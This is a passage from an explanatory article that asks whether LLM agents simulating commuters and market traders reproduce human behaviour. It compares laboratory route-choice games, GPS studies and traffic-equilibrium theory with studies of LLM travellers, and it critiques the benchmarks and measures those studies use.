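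An example in Tubaro (2009), *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?*, helps show why there was no bug. Buyers value five units at 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, and sellers can supply five at costs of 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1. The largest total gain is 15, from matching 10 with 1, 8 with 3 and 6 with 5. Matching 10 with 9, 8 with 7 and so on would also avoid losses but gain only 5. The better matches are more likely in the auction because buyers with high values tend to bid high, even when they bid at random, and the highest bid has priority.

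Critics have since found several differences between the random programs and people that efficiency does not measure. In Gjerstad and Shachat's *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, the median standard deviation of prices within a trading period is 8.53 for the programs and 1.70 for people, so the programs' prices are about five times as scattered. Cliff and Bruten (1997), in *Zero is Not Enough*, showed that the programs' average price can be far from the equilibrium when supply and demand are not symmetrical. Programs with a simple ability to learn came much closer to the human data. Ladley reports that the gap between actual and theoretical profits tended to shrink slightly from day to day among people, but not among the programs.

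Gjerstad and Shachat also dispute that the market's rules explain the high efficiency. An auctioneer doesn't know what a good is worth to each buyer, and so could not stop anyone from overpaying. Refusing to trade at a loss is therefore a form of rationality in the trader, as Tubaro also concludes. This is a fair objection to the name "zero intelligence" and to the claim that motives don't matter. But it does not make efficiency a better test of whether traders are human-like, because an efficiency of 99 per cent doesn't distinguish business students from one line of code that prevents trades at a loss. The two can be told apart by the scatter of their prices or by changing supply and demand.

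### How much a pass is worth

A pass is evidence that agents are human-like only to the extent that human-like agents are more likely to pass than other agents. After a pass, the odds that the agents are human-like equal the earlier odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio,

P(pass | human-like) / P(pass | not human-like).

Suppose the test is whether exactly 15 agents are on route 1 on the last day, and that human-like agents would pass it 90 per cent of the time. Coin-tossers would pass less than 4 per cent of the time, so human-like agents would be about 25 times as likely to pass. If the agents were equally likely beforehand to be either kind, a pass would raise the probability that they are human-like from 50 to 96 per cent.

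A more likely alternative to coin-tossing is that LLM agents move away from slow routes but resemble commuters in no other way. If such agents passed the test 80 per cent of the time, the likelihood ratio would be 1.125, and a pass would raise the probability that the simulated drivers behave like commuters only from 50 to 53 per cent. A failure would be more informative, lowering that probability to 33 per cent.

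These percentages are invented, but researchers could estimate the real ones. For the bottom of the fraction, they can run simple rules like the eight-minute one through the same simulator, which takes very little computing. For the top, they need to observe people choosing between the same two routes. If people keep switching, so that the number on route 1 varies around 15, then agents that keep it at exactly 15 for two weeks are behaving less like people, and the ratio for that result could be below 1.

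A better test would use a change to which people and drivers following cautious rules are likely to respond differently. A lane closure may not be enough, since drivers following the eight-minute rule can also reach the new equilibrium. A toll is more promising because drivers have to weigh money against time. A $4 toll on route 1 is equivalent to 20 minutes for drivers who value an hour at $12, and in equilibrium 10 of them stay on that route. For drivers who value an hour at $24, the toll is equivalent to 10 minutes, and 12 stay. The split then depends on how much the agents value their time, which researchers can compare with figures for real travellers.

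### When the split is enough

The original check is still worth running because it can expose broken agents. If all 40 agents kept taking a 140-minute route while the other was nearly empty, planners shouldn't trust them to simulate a real network, however believable their explanations sounded. Some LLM populations fail to balance two routes, so passing isn't guaranteed.

Some planning questions can be answered with only the equilibrium volume on each road. Boyles and colleagues mention total travel time, total distance driven and the traffic through a neighbourhood where residents are worried about it. If real traffic is close to equilibrium, it helps that many kinds of driver produce the same volumes, because the forecast can be accurate even if the planner is wrong about the drivers. Sunder makes a similar point about markets, finding that their efficiency depends little on how traders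 behave.

However, a planner with these questions doesn't need LLM agents. One line of algebra gives the 15 and 25, and standard algorithms can compute the equilibrium for a city. LLM agents would be worth their extra cost for questions that the equilibrium leaves open, such as which commuters a toll would affect or how long traffic would take to settle after a bridge closed. Agents that pass the two-route test have yet to be tested on those questions.

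## How closely real commuters follow the equilibria

When people play the two-route game in a laboratory, they do keep switching. Selten, Chmura and colleagues (2007), in *Commuters route choice behaviour*, had students in Bonn play it for 200 rounds, in twelve sessions of 18 players each. With n_M players on the main road and n_S on the side road, the trips took

t_M = 6 + 2n_M and t_S = 12 + 3n_S,

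and each player earned 40 minus the travel time, in points that the experimenters exchanged for money. In user equilibrium 12 players take the main road and 6 the side road, and everyone travels for 30 units of time. In half of the sessions, players learned only how long their own trip had taken. In the other half they also saw the time on the other road.

On average, the students matched the theory almost perfectly. The mean number on the side road was 5.98 in the first kind of session and 6.06 in the second, and the median was 6 in all twelve sessions. But the number fluctuated until the last round of every session, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 1.53 to 1.94. If the numbers followed a bell curve, exactly six students were on the side road in only a fifth to a quarter of rounds. About a quarter of the students changed road from one round to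 the next.

The game also has a "mixed" equilibrium, which allows for such movement. In it, every player picks the main road with probability 0.68, independently of the other players and of earlier rounds. Selten and colleagues rejected this equilibrium too, because it predicts too few players on the side road and far too many changes of road. They also wrote a simple learning program in which simulated players become more likely to repeat choices that have paid well.

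| In the Bonn game | Wardrop's equilibrium | Mixed equilibrium | Students (lowest to highest session) | Learning program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average number on the side road | 6 | 5.72 | 5.85–6.17 | 5.88 |
| Standard deviation of that number | 0 | 1.98 | 1.53–1.94 | 1.65 |
| Changes of road per round | 0, if nobody swaps | 7.8 | 3.67–5.28 | 5.17 |

The program's success should count for somewhat less because Selten and colleagues tried 12,100 sets of starting values, and only one set put all six of their statistics within the human range. Still, a few lines of arithmetic can evidently match both people's average behavior and its fluctuations. An LLM population that matched both would therefore pass a harder test than matching the equilibrium, but this wouldn't show that it reasons like a commuter.

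### Players who respond in opposite ways

The students also differed in how they reacted to a bad trip. Some changed road after a low payoff, which Selten and colleagues call a direct response. Others changed after a high one, presumably expecting the good road to attract a crowd. For each player, the paper counts changes and stays after payoffs below 10 (c₋ and s₋) and above 10 (c₊ and s₊), and combines them into

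Q = (c₋s₊ − c₊s₋) / (c₋s₊ + c₊s₋).

A player who changed roads after 30 of 60 bad rounds but only 10 of 60 good ones would have a Q of 0.67. Selten and colleagues count anyone above 0.5 as a direct responder and anyone below −0.5 as a contrary responder. Of the students, 44 per cent were direct, 14 per cent were contrary and 42 per cent were neither. A few never changed roads.

Having both types helps keep the average steady. If everybody responded directly, a crowded road would empty the next day and the other would fill up. In *The Minority Game*, a review of research on a related game, Kets (2007) explains that a rule works well as long as enough other players follow the opposite one, and that simulated players sort themselves into groups whose actions cancel out. *Contrarians do better*, a later two-route experiment, also found more direct responders than contrary ones, and the contrary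 ones earned more on average. Its players reached user equilibrium several times but never stayed there.

The fluctuations, with a standard deviation of 1.7, would lengthen the average trip in Bonn by about 0.8 units, or less than 3 per cent, so players had little to gain by ending them. Players who changed road more often tended to earn less.

### Market-entry games

Economists found the same mix of orderly totals and disorderly individuals in market-entry games, in which each player decides whether to enter a market. Staying out pays a fixed amount, and entering pays less the more players enter. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman ran such a game and wrote in 1988 that the result looked like magic. The number of entrants stayed within two of the market's capacity, although the players could not communicate.

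Rapoport, Erev and colleagues then reported in *Equilibrium Play in Large Group Market Entry Games* (1998) that equilibrium theory described total entry extremely well, but that players differed substantially from one another and practice did not reduce the differences. According to Duffy and Hopkins in *Learning, Information and Sorting in Market Entry Games* (2004), no group in the earlier experiments had played any equilibrium at the individual level.

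*A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, by Camerer, Ho and Chong, offers one explanation of how players can get close to equilibrium without coordinating. In its model, some players choose at random, one-step thinkers respond to the random players, two-step thinkers respond to a mixture of both, and so on. An average of 1.5 steps fits the data from many games. In the first round in Bonn, one-step thinkers would expect an even split, which would make the main road much quicker, so they would take it. Two-step thinkers would expect the main road to be crowded and take the side road. If the number of steps follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1.5, about 6.5 of the 18 players take the side road, close to the equilibrium of 6, although most of them have misjudged what the others will do.

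Duffy and Hopkins tested whether more time or information would bring individuals' behavior closer to equilibrium. They had proved that, under two standard models of learning, players eventually split into those who always enter and those who never do. Their nine groups of six played 100 rounds of a game in which two should enter. Some players saw only their own payoff, some also saw how many had entered, and some saw what each of the others had done. The table gives the percentage of the last 50 rounds in which each player entered, for one group that saw the number of entrants and one that saw each player's choice.

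| What players saw | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Player 4 | Player 5 | Player 6 | Average number of entrants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many entered | 0 | 46 | 54 | 60 | 0 | 44 | 2.04 |
| Who entered | 2 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 98 | 2.00 |

The averages are practically the same, but four people in the first group were still switching between going in and staying out, while the second group held an equilibrium for the last 46 rounds. Of the other two groups that could see everyone's choices, one settled for the last 15 rounds and the other held an equilibrium for only seven rounds in a row. So six people can hold an equilibrium when each can see what the other five choose. Commuters can't see everyone else's choices, and neither could the players in Bonn, who had not settled after 200 rounds, which is most of a year at one round per working day.

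### When people leave for work

The human evidence on departure times fits the theory less well, even on average. In *Study on departure time choice behavior in commute problem with stochastic bottleneck*, Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2020) had 120 students in Beijing play Vickrey's game in groups of 20 for 150 rounds. Players chose from 16 departure times, ten minutes apart, and were due at work at 9:00. Queueing carried twice the penalty of being early, and being late carried five times the penalty. The bottleneck's capacity varied randomly each day between 1.33 and 4 commuters per ten minutes, and players knew the range but not the day's capacity.

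If all players had minimised their average cost, every regularly used departure time would have had the same average cost. Instead, the most popular time, around 8:10, had the lowest average cost, and leaving at 9:00 or later had a high one. The number of players leaving at each time fluctuated until the end. Departure times with higher average costs also had more variable costs, and Lu and colleagues interpret this as a sign that players sought risk, accepting a higher average cost for the chance of a very low cost on some days.

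Habit could produce much the same picture. In the session that the paper describes in detail, the player with the lowest average cost mostly left between 8:00 and 8:30, and the one with the highest mostly between 8:40 and 9:10. The other sessions were similar. In Vickrey's equilibrium identical commuters all pay the same, so persistent winners and losers are a departure from it whatever their motive. (One student in another session misread costs as earnings and kept choosing very early or very late times, a kind of human error that a modeller might not think to simulate.)

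The experiment also measured how people react to arriving late, which researchers could not test with the 40 LLM commuters' arrival times. Among players who saw only their own results and arrived ten to twenty minutes late, 54 per cent left earlier in the next round, 32 per cent left at the same time and 14 per cent left even later. The LLM traveller that Xiao and colleagues describe was 11 minutes late once and left at 5:57 the next morning. A single case proves little, but researchers could compute the same three percentages for thousands of simulated travellers and compare them with the players' figures.

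In an earlier experiment, summarised by Lu and colleagues, players decided whether and when to queue for a ferry. When the ferry that arrived could be either of two sizes, even the group's overall behaviour diverged from equilibrium. Aggregate behaviour therefore often matches equilibrium in the simple games, but it may not when capacity is uncertain, as it is on most roads.

*Peak-Hour Road Congestion Pricing* (Kreindler, 2024) describes a field experiment in Bangalore that charged commuters for driving at busy times and tracked their trips by GPS. In a post for the IGC, a research centre for economic growth, Kreindler writes that commuters there spent an average of 1.5 hours driving each weekday at 14 kilometres an hour. Their responses to the charges showed that they valued their time highly and were moderately inflexible about when they travelled.

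The experiment measured preferences and did not test whether Bangalore's traffic was in equilibrium. Kreindler then simulated how traffic would respond to the best possible charges, and found only a small reduction in travel times and small gains for commuters. In Vickrey's model, by contrast, the ideal toll removes the whole queue. The results differ mainly because delay on Bangalore's roads rises moderately and steadily with the density of traffic. LLM agents could therefore reproduce the bottleneck equilibrium exactly and still give a planner in Bangalore the wrong forecast, however closely they behaved like people.

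### Drivers followed by GPS

*Do People Use the Shortest Path?* (Zhu and Levinson, 2015) compared the routes drivers took with the quickest ones available, using 25,157 trips by 143 drivers around Minneapolis and St Paul. Only 34 per cent of trips followed the quickest route exactly, and many of those were short trips with no real alternative. Among commutes, the share was 13.5 per cent.

The time lost was usually small. About half of all trips took less than 30 seconds longer than the quickest route would have, and almost 90 per cent took less than five minutes longer. Five minutes is still about a fifth of the average 24-minute commute, though, and some detours added much more. The study did not treat a stop of under five minutes as the end of a trip, so some detours may have been for errands such as dropping off a child. It also calculated the quickest routes from average speeds over several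 weeks, and a driver might have known that traffic was different on a particular morning. Zhu and Levinson had recruited people whose commute a new bridge was likely to affect, so some of them may still have been adjusting. These explanations could account for some of the detours, but hardly all of them, since more than 86 per cent of commutes did not follow the quickest route.

Wardrop's equilibrium might still predict the traffic on each road if drivers' deviations cancel out. Yildirimoglu and Kahraman (2018), in *Searching for empirical evidence on traffic equilibrium*, checked both drivers' routes and the traffic on each road, using about 190,000 taxi trips from a single day in Shenzhen. They used the taxis' actual travel times to work out the quickest route for each trip, which is the route a driver in user equilibrium would take. They then did the same with the travel times of empty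 roads.

| Predicted route | Trips matched exactly | Variation in traffic between junctions explained |
|---|---|---|
| Quickest in actual traffic (user equilibrium) | 28% | 89% |
| Quickest on empty roads | 28% | 75% |

The equilibrium predicts most of the traffic correctly but gets most individual routes wrong. It predicts those routes no better than assuming that drivers ignore congestion. The 89 per cent figure makes the equilibrium look slightly better than it is, because both predictions use each trip's real start and destination, and with that information even the assumption that drivers ignore congestion explains 75 per cent. Taxi drivers are also not ordinary commuters. Even so, this is good evidence that the equilibrium can be useful for predicting traffic volumes without describing how individual drivers behave.

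### A population that fits too well

Liu and colleagues' 40 LLM drivers held the exact equilibrium for two weeks. If a human group hit the exact equilibrium on a quarter of days, as in the steadiest Bonn sessions, and each day were independent, it would have about a one in a thousand chance of hitting it five days running. Drivers who follow the eight-minute rule do so every time. A perfect and lasting fit is therefore evidence that the LLM drivers are less like people, even though an average near 15 would be slight evidence that they resemble people.

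The strength of this evidence depends on how well a laboratory represents commuting. The students in Bonn could change roads without planning and went through 200 simulated mornings in an hour and a half, so they may have switched more than drivers do. But real commuters also vary their routes. Over three weeks, Zhu and Levinson's GPS devices recorded 657 trips to work by 95 people, on 249 different routes. If routes that overlap by 80 per cent count as the same, there were 163, or an average of 1.7 per person.

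Adding randomness alone doesn't fix the problem. The mixed equilibrium in Bonn predicts nearly the right amount of fluctuation, but 72 per cent more road changes than the students made. A simulation with LLM drivers needs to match the average, the fluctuation and the switching rate together, and to include drivers who respond to a bad trip in opposite ways.

### Looser definitions of equilibrium

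Transport researchers have long known that drivers don't all find the quickest route, and have developed two main ways to relax Wardrop's condition. In a stochastic user equilibrium, which Carlos Daganzo and Yosef Sheffi introduced in 1977, each traveller takes the route that seems quickest, but perceives travel times with some random error. Nobody believes that switching would save time, though some are mistaken. In a common version, called logit, the share of drivers on route r is

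exp(−θc_r) / Σ_k exp(−θc_k),

where c_r is the route's travel time, the sum covers all the routes, and a larger θ means smaller errors. The travel times depend on the shares, so the two have to be solved together. On Liu and colleagues' two routes, a θ of 0.1 per minute puts about 16 drivers on route 1, which takes 68 minutes, and 24 on route 2, which takes 64. As θ grows, the split approaches 15 and 25.

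This allows slower routes to stay in use, but it doesn't determine how often drivers switch. If each driver's error is a lasting misjudgment or preference, the same 16 people take route 1 every day. If drivers make a new error each morning, 48 per cent of them change route from one day to the next, but the predicted split is the same.

The other approach, boundedly rational user equilibrium, assumes that travellers accept any route that is no more than some threshold slower than the quickest. Hani Mahmassani and Gang-Len Chang first used it for departure times. With a threshold of five minutes, which would cover almost 90 per cent of the trips around Minneapolis, Liu and colleagues' drivers could be in equilibrium with 14, 15 or 16 of them on route 1. The theory doesn't predict which of these will occur. Zhu and Levinson also cite a finding that a congestion charge can make traffic worse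 if the threshold is large enough.

As a benchmark for LLM agents, the threshold version is fairer than Wardrop's but easier to pass. If drivers choose by tossing a coin, between 14 and 16 of them end up on route 1 about three times as often as exactly 15. The threshold version also explains only part of what people do. Drivers who tolerate small losses should stop switching routes once they are within the threshold, but the players in Bonn never stopped. Wang, Duan and colleagues (2024) note in *AI-Driven Day-to-Day Route Choice* that models of day-to-day traffic still don't reproduce these persistent deviations well. They therefore compared their LLM travellers with laboratory records of people as well as with theory.

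## LLM travellers compared with records of human travellers

Wang and colleagues call their simulated traveller LLMTraveler. Like other LLM agents it has a written profile, which here includes an attitude to risk and several personality traits, and a memory. The memory holds the number of times it has taken each route and a weighted average of the travel times. After a trip of T minutes, the program updates that route's average E by the formula

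E_new = 0.2T + 0.8E_old,

so the latest trip counts for 20 per cent, the one before it for 16 per cent, and the last ten for almost 90 per cent. The daily prompt also includes yesterday's travel times. It tells the LLM to think step by step, to consider less explored routes as well as familiar ones, and to state a reason before the choice.

The agents played a game that people had already played in a laboratory. Sixteen travellers choose between two routes, for 100 days in the LLM version. In scenario 1 the routes are identical and take 6 + 2f minutes with f travellers on them, so at user equilibrium eight travellers take each route and every trip lasts 22 minutes. In the other four scenarios the routes differ, and at equilibrium about 11 travellers take route 1 and 5 take route 2. Wang and colleagues ran every scenario three times with each of five LLMs: OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, two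 sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, and Yi-medium. All five are long out of date, but the method is still useful because it involves testing LLM agents and people in the same game and reporting more than the average.

### Matching the mean by moving as a herd

In the laboratory, the mean travel time was within about 2 per cent of equilibrium on both routes in all five scenarios. The LLM agents' means were within 10 per cent of equilibrium in 45 of 50 cases (five LLMs, five scenarios, two routes), so most of them would pass a test that looked only at means.

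The table shows scenario 1. Its last column is calculated from the published figures. When 8 + d travellers take one route and 8 − d take the other, the average trip takes 22 + d²/4 minutes.

| Scenario 1 | Mean time on route 1 (minutes) | Distance from equilibrium | Standard deviation | Average trip per traveller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 22.1 | 0.4% | 3.6 | 22.8 |
| GPT-4o | 22.3 | 1.3% | 13.2 | 32.9 |
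| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.1 | 4.9% | 6.2 | 24.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.7 | 7.6% | 4.7 | 23.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 24.0 | 8.9% | 5.3 | 24.0 |
| Yi-medium | 26.7 | 21.5% | 5.0 | 24.9 |

GPT-4o has the best mean of the five LLMs but by far the worst traffic. Its agents tended to choose the same route as one another whatever their profiles, so they switched routes together. Route 1 takes 38 minutes when all 16 agents are on it and 6 when they are all on route 2. The mean of those two times is 22 minutes, but no agent was on route 1 when it took 6. The paper's example of a GPT-4o agent's memory records such a day, with 6 minutes on route 1 and 38 on route 2. The same agent's weighted averages are 33.4 and 31.8 minutes, close to the prediction in the last column of the table.

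GPT-4o ranks first and Yi-medium last by the mean, but GPT-4o ranks last by the average trip, eight minutes behind Yi-medium. The same happened in the other scenarios, where GPT-4o's standard deviation was about three times the human figure. Wang and colleagues conclude that a larger LLM does not necessarily produce more realistic switching.

As in Bonn, random choice nearly matches people's fluctuations but produces too much switching. If the 16 travellers in scenario 1 chose routes by tossing coins, the mean would be 22 minutes, the standard deviation 4.0 and the average trip 23.0. These figures are closer to the human ones than any LLM's. But on average, half of the travellers would change route each day, whereas about a third of people did so when both routes had taken equally long.

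The routes in scenario 1 differ only in their names, yet all five LLMs sent more traffic to route 1 on average. The excess was slight for GPT-4o but more than two agents for Yi-medium. One Yi-medium agent had averaged 27.6 minutes on route 1 and 19.9 on route 2, but still picked route 1. Its stated reason was that an extroverted, agreeable person might prefer a more harmonious spread of traffic. A preference for whichever option comes first seems a more likely cause. The explanations are unreliable in other ways too. For example, a Llama agent wrote that it would take route 2 with probability 0.7, then took route 2 simply because it was better.

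### Three habits of human drivers

The laboratory experiment had identified three patterns in how people switch, and Wang and colleagues looked for each of them in the agents.

The slower a route was compared with the other one, the more likely people are to leave it, but some leave even when their own route was quicker. According to the paper, the agents did this too, but the evidence is uneven. For GPT-3.5, travel time had no statistically detectable effect on leaving route 1 in any scenario. GPT-4o reacted more strongly to travel time than people did. If all 16 travellers are on route 1 in scenario 1, their trip takes 38 minutes, while the empty route takes 6. The curve fitted to people's choices predicts that 57 per cent of them, or nine travellers, will leave the next day, which almost restores the equilibrium in one step. The curve for GPT-4o predicts that 93 per cent will leave, which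 moves the jam to the other route.

When the two routes differ in design but have had equal travel times, people leave them at different rates. In scenario 3, the fitted rates are 19 per cent a day for route 1 and 40 per cent for route 2. The agents, by contrast, left both routes at nearly the same rate. The difference in people's rates is largely arithmetic. The split of 11 people on route 1 and 5 on route 2 lasts only if about equal numbers switch each way. About two do, which is a much larger share of 5 than of 11.

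By the same arithmetic, the result for the agents looks doubtful. GPT-3.5's fitted switching rates in scenario 3 are 21 and 22 per cent. At the equilibrium split, two agents a day would leave route 1 and only one would join it. Traffic would drift towards an even split, but route 1 carried 11.7 agents on average. Perhaps the researchers divided the number of switches by all 16 agents rather than by the number on each route, which would automatically make the two rates nearly equal. Anyone could check this in the public code.

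Third, people's response to the same time difference depended on which route they had taken. In scenario 2, 48 per cent of people left route 2 when it had been 20 minutes slower, while 27 per cent left route 1 when it had been slower by the same amount. The agents showed a smaller gap in the same direction, with 39 per cent leaving route 2 and 24 per cent leaving route 1.

Wang and colleagues then moved their agents to a larger network with four pairs of origins and destinations and five routes for each pair. They had no human records for this network, so they compared the agents with a standard choice formula and a program that learns by trial and error. The GPT-3.5 agents, the formula and the learning program all ended with an average trip of about 71 minutes. By day 100, the GPT-4o agents had almost stopped changing routes. The same LLM had switched far too much on two roads but hardly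 switched at all on this network, so a realistic switching rate in one set-up doesn't guarantee a realistic rate in another. It is unclear what caused the difference because several things had changed at once, including the temperature and a new line in the profile telling the agent to be selfish.

### People, two LLMs and a learning program in one game

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025; a different Wang), in *Comparing AI and human decision-making mechanisms in daily collaborative experiments*, collected their own human records from 75 students at Zhejiang University, in five groups of 15. Nine members of each group chose between an expressway and one local road, and the other six between the same expressway and another local road. The students made four choices a day for 40 simulated days. An empty expressway takes 5 minutes and an empty local road 15, but the expressway takes 16 minutes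 with seven cars and would take almost four hours with all 15. In equilibrium, seven travellers use the expressway and four use each local road.

Five groups of GPT-3.5 agents, five of GPT-4o agents and five of reinforcement learners (programs that learn from rewards by trial and error) played the same game. The prompts described the game neutrally and gave no advice on how to behave.

| | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Reinforcement learning |
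|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group's total travel time per round (equilibrium: 240 minutes) | 270 | 370 | 339 | 246 |
| Overlap with equilibrium in the last 40 rounds (1 = identical) | 0.973 | 0.900 | 0.925 | 0.971 |
| Changes of route per traveller per day | 0.78 | 0.17 | 1.24 | 0.71 |
| Travellers who stick to their route regardless of traffic, at first | 40% | 89% | 23% | 51% |

By the last ten days the LLM groups were fairly close to equilibrium. Their overlap of 0.900 means that about one and a half of the 15 travellers were on the wrong road, compared with less than half a traveller in the human groups. The LLMs differed from people much more in how often they changed route. GPT-3.5 agents did so about a fifth as often as people, and GPT-4o agents 60 per cent more often. A population with equal numbers of each would change route 0.7 times a day, close to the human rate, but few of its agents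 would behave like the students.

During the experiment, the share of students who kept switching routes regardless of traffic fell from 20 to 5 per cent, while the same share among GPT-4o agents rose from 15 to 27 per cent. The share of students who stuck to their route rose from 40 to 64 per cent.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues suggest that LLMs do worse because they learn from text alone and have no experience of the physical world. They did not test this, and the results for the reinforcement learners, in the last column of the table, count against it. Those programs have no experience of the physical world either, yet they were the closest to people on nearly every measure. The paper's explanation is that the researchers had built their own understanding of the problem into what these programs observe and what earns them a reward. That may be right, but it would mean that the programs matched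 people because the reward was well chosen, not because they think like commuters.

Both LLMs are old, and the gap may have closed since. *Similar aggregate but divergent disaggregate responses in human and AI* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, reports tests of DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Max in a game about parcel delivery rather than traffic. With rewards and penalties, people and both newer LLMs shifted towards slower delivery overall, but the responses that made up those totals differed.

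### Fitting an agent to each person

If an untrained LLM doesn't behave like people, researchers can try to fit it to them. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), who also ran the bottleneck experiment, did this with one of the Zhejiang groups in *Aligning LLM agents with human learning and adjustment behavior*. They gave each of the 15 students a simulated counterpart, fitted the counterparts to the first 80 rounds and tested them on the last 80.

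The fitting changes only the persona, a written description of how the traveller decides. A second LLM does the work:

1. It compares the agent's choices with the student's over the last eight rounds and writes a criticism of the persona for every wrong one.
2. It combines the criticisms into several possible revisions.
3. It runs the agent again with each revised persona and keeps the best, provided that it makes fewer mistakes than the old one.
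4. It merges the winner with a description based on a longer stretch of the student's history, so that a few unusual rounds don't distort the persona.

In the test, the fitted agents predicted 65.5 per cent of choices correctly. Unfitted GPT-4o agents with a memory of past trips predicted 54.9 per cent. Two versions whose prompts followed established theories of how travellers learn predicted only 41 per cent, less than the 50 per cent expected from tossing a coin.

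The fitted agents are a clear improvement on the other LLM agents, but the paper doesn't compare them with a simple rule. The published choice shares show that predicting each student's preferred route from the first 80 rounds for every one of the last 80 would have been right 62.4 per cent of the time. The fitted agents did three percentage points better than this rule, which needs no LLM, and the unfitted agents did worse than it.

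An even simpler rule, predicting that everybody would repeat their last choice, might have been more accurate than all of them. Across the five human groups, students made four choices a day and changed route 0.78 times a day. If this group was typical, the rule would have been right at least 70 per cent of the time. Yet it would be useless as a simulation, since its travellers would never change route, which is a reason to doubt accuracy as the measure. Planners need to know whether an agent switches after the same experiences as the person does.

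Liu and colleagues have a second measure for this. They calculate how often each student switched after a bad trip and stayed after a good one, treat the two numbers as an arrow on a graph, and compare its direction with that of the agent's arrow. The fitted agents scored 0.974 out of 1, but the theory-based agents scored 0.963 and 0.970 even though they got most choices wrong. For student 10, one of the theory-based agents scored 1.000 on this measure and 0.010 on a measure of choosing the right route. The arrow's direction doesn't show which road the traveller is on. The measure also ignores the arrow's length, so an agent that switches and stays half as often as the student still scores 1.

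The results for individual students are more informative. The fitted agents did very well for the three students who nearly always took the local road, and much less well for students who changed their habits. Student 14 took the local road 90 per cent of the time in the first half and 40 per cent in the second. The fitted agent still beat the other LLM agents for that student, but its score was the lowest of the fitted agents' 15 scores.

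The fitted personas are at least readable. Student 11's persona describes the expressway as unreliable, citing a trip of 72.8 minutes, and the local road as the safer choice. This fits the student's record of taking the local road in 79 of the last 80 rounds, but a persona based on habit alone would fit it too. Nobody asked the student which explanation was true, and the two would lead to different predictions if the expressway got an extra lane.

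### When the yardstick is a theory of human bias

*Reproducing human biases in route choice using large language models*, by Han, Ma and colleagues (2026), compares LLM agents' choices mainly with cumulative prospect theory rather than with human records. Kahneman and his fellow psychologist Amos Tversky developed the theory to describe how people choose under risk. According to the theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, such as the expected travel time. They tend to avoid risk when they stand to gain and to seek it when they stand to lose. They also weigh losses more heavily than equal gains and give too much weight to small probabilities. Han and colleagues gave LLM agents routes with uncertain travel times and found choices that fit this pattern.

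Prospect theory rests on many experiments with people, so the result is indirect evidence of human-like choice. It is weaker evidence than a match with travellers who faced the same routes, because prospect theory is among the best-known ideas in psychology and an LLM's training data surely included it. The prompt also partly produces the result, since it assigns each agent a risk preference and explains that a cautious traveller should favour predictable routes and a risk-seeking one faster but less predictable routes. It would be more surprising if the same agent switched from cautious to risk-seeking when a gain became a loss, because a fixed risk preference doesn't imply that switch.

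Han and colleagues hope to use LLM agents to estimate the theory's parameters, such as how much more travellers dislike arriving late than they like arriving early. Modellers now estimate these from surveys, which are slow and cover few kinds of people. But the parameters matter to planners because they differ between populations, so checking the LLM's estimates requires data from the population in question.

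### Whole days in a simulated town

Liu, Li and Ma (2025) built a more ambitious simulation, *GATSim*, in which the agents plan their entire day. (This Liu leads a different team, at Tongji University in Shanghai.) The simulated town has 13 locations, roads and two metro lines, and its 70 inhabitants have families, jobs and friends. The paper reports that the agents reached traffic states comparable to user equilibrium.

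GATSim's evidence comes from three simulated days. On Monday most commuters left at about 7:20 to be at work by 8:00, and only seven arrived on time. By Wednesday many were leaving earlier, traffic had spread over more roads and slightly more people took the metro, so the agents clearly learned something. But the paper shows this with maps of congestion at four times of the morning, and reports neither an equilibrium for the town nor how much time any agent could still have saved by changing plans. Sun and Li describe closeness to user equilibrium as just a "consistency check" on their own traffic model, to be passed before moving on to harder cases, and GATSim's results don't yet amount to such a check.

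To assess individual behaviour, Liu, Li and Ma had five people play the agents' roles in ten situations each. An LLM judge, OpenAI's o1, rated the agent's reasoning and plan more realistic 23 times and the person's 20 times, with 7 ties. They conclude that agents did at least as well as people in 60 per cent of cases, but that figure includes the ties, and by the same count people did at least as well as agents in 54 per cent.

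Liu, Li and Ma's check on the judge doesn't rule out random verdicts. They tested whether agents won more than a third of the time, counting a tie as half a win. The agents did, but a judge flipping a coin between the two answers would also have let them pass, since they would have won about half the time. The human answers are also a weak benchmark, because the five people were acting out invented characters and struggled with the amount of background they had to read. Beating them therefore doesn't show that an agent behaves like a commuter.

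The paper's list of errors is more useful than the score. Agents remembered traffic jams from before the simulation began and planned lunch for seven in the evening. Two parents each arranged to collect their only child from school, at different times. Agents also rarely turned down suggestions from family or friends, and often went to exhibitions and films regardless of their supposed tastes, which Liu, Li and Ma attribute to LLMs' training as helpful assistants. This last fault would matter in a forecast, because the simulated population would share more cars and visit more museums than a real one.

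### Checking the days against GPS and phone records

*When Plausible Is Not Realistic* (Santos, Viana and Silva, 2026) compares two LLM-based city simulators, AgentSociety and CitySim, with the recorded movements of people in Greater Paris and Shanghai, a comparison that GATSim lacks. The simulations gave about 500 agents in each city the homes and workplaces of real residents and covered seven or ten days. CitySim's code isn't public, so Santos and colleagues rebuilt it from its published description, and the original might perform differently.

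Agents made many short trips and few long ones, and most stayed within a limited area, as people do. In Paris, AgentSociety got the mix of activities nearly right, except for too little shopping. The order of activities was less accurate. Agents tended to visit the right areas but often at the wrong time, with the busiest hour off by 3 to 12 hours.

To judge the size of the errors, Santos and colleagues drew a second sample of 500 real people from the Shanghai data and compared it with the first. This is a useful baseline because two groups of real people never match exactly, and the difference between them shows how close a simulation could be expected to get. The first three rows below give the average amount by which one distribution would have to shift to become the other.

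| Difference from the first Shanghai sample | AgentSociety | CitySim | Second sample of real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip length | 8.7 km | 4.0 km | 0.5 km |
| Trip duration | 9.3 minutes | 19.3 minutes | 0.3 minutes |
| Time spent at each place | 4.8 hours | 36.4 hours | 0.3 hours |
| Overlap of flows between areas (1 = identical) | 0.135 | 0.054 | 0.297 |

The last row shows why the second human sample is needed. Two samples of real people overlap by only 0.297, because 500 people are too few to fill in a map of a huge city, so AgentSociety's overlap of 0.135 is almost half of what is achievable. In the other rows, the simulators' errors are at least eight times the difference between the human samples, so sample size doesn't explain them. Santos and colleagues could not draw a second sample in Paris, which makes the low overlaps there harder to interpret.

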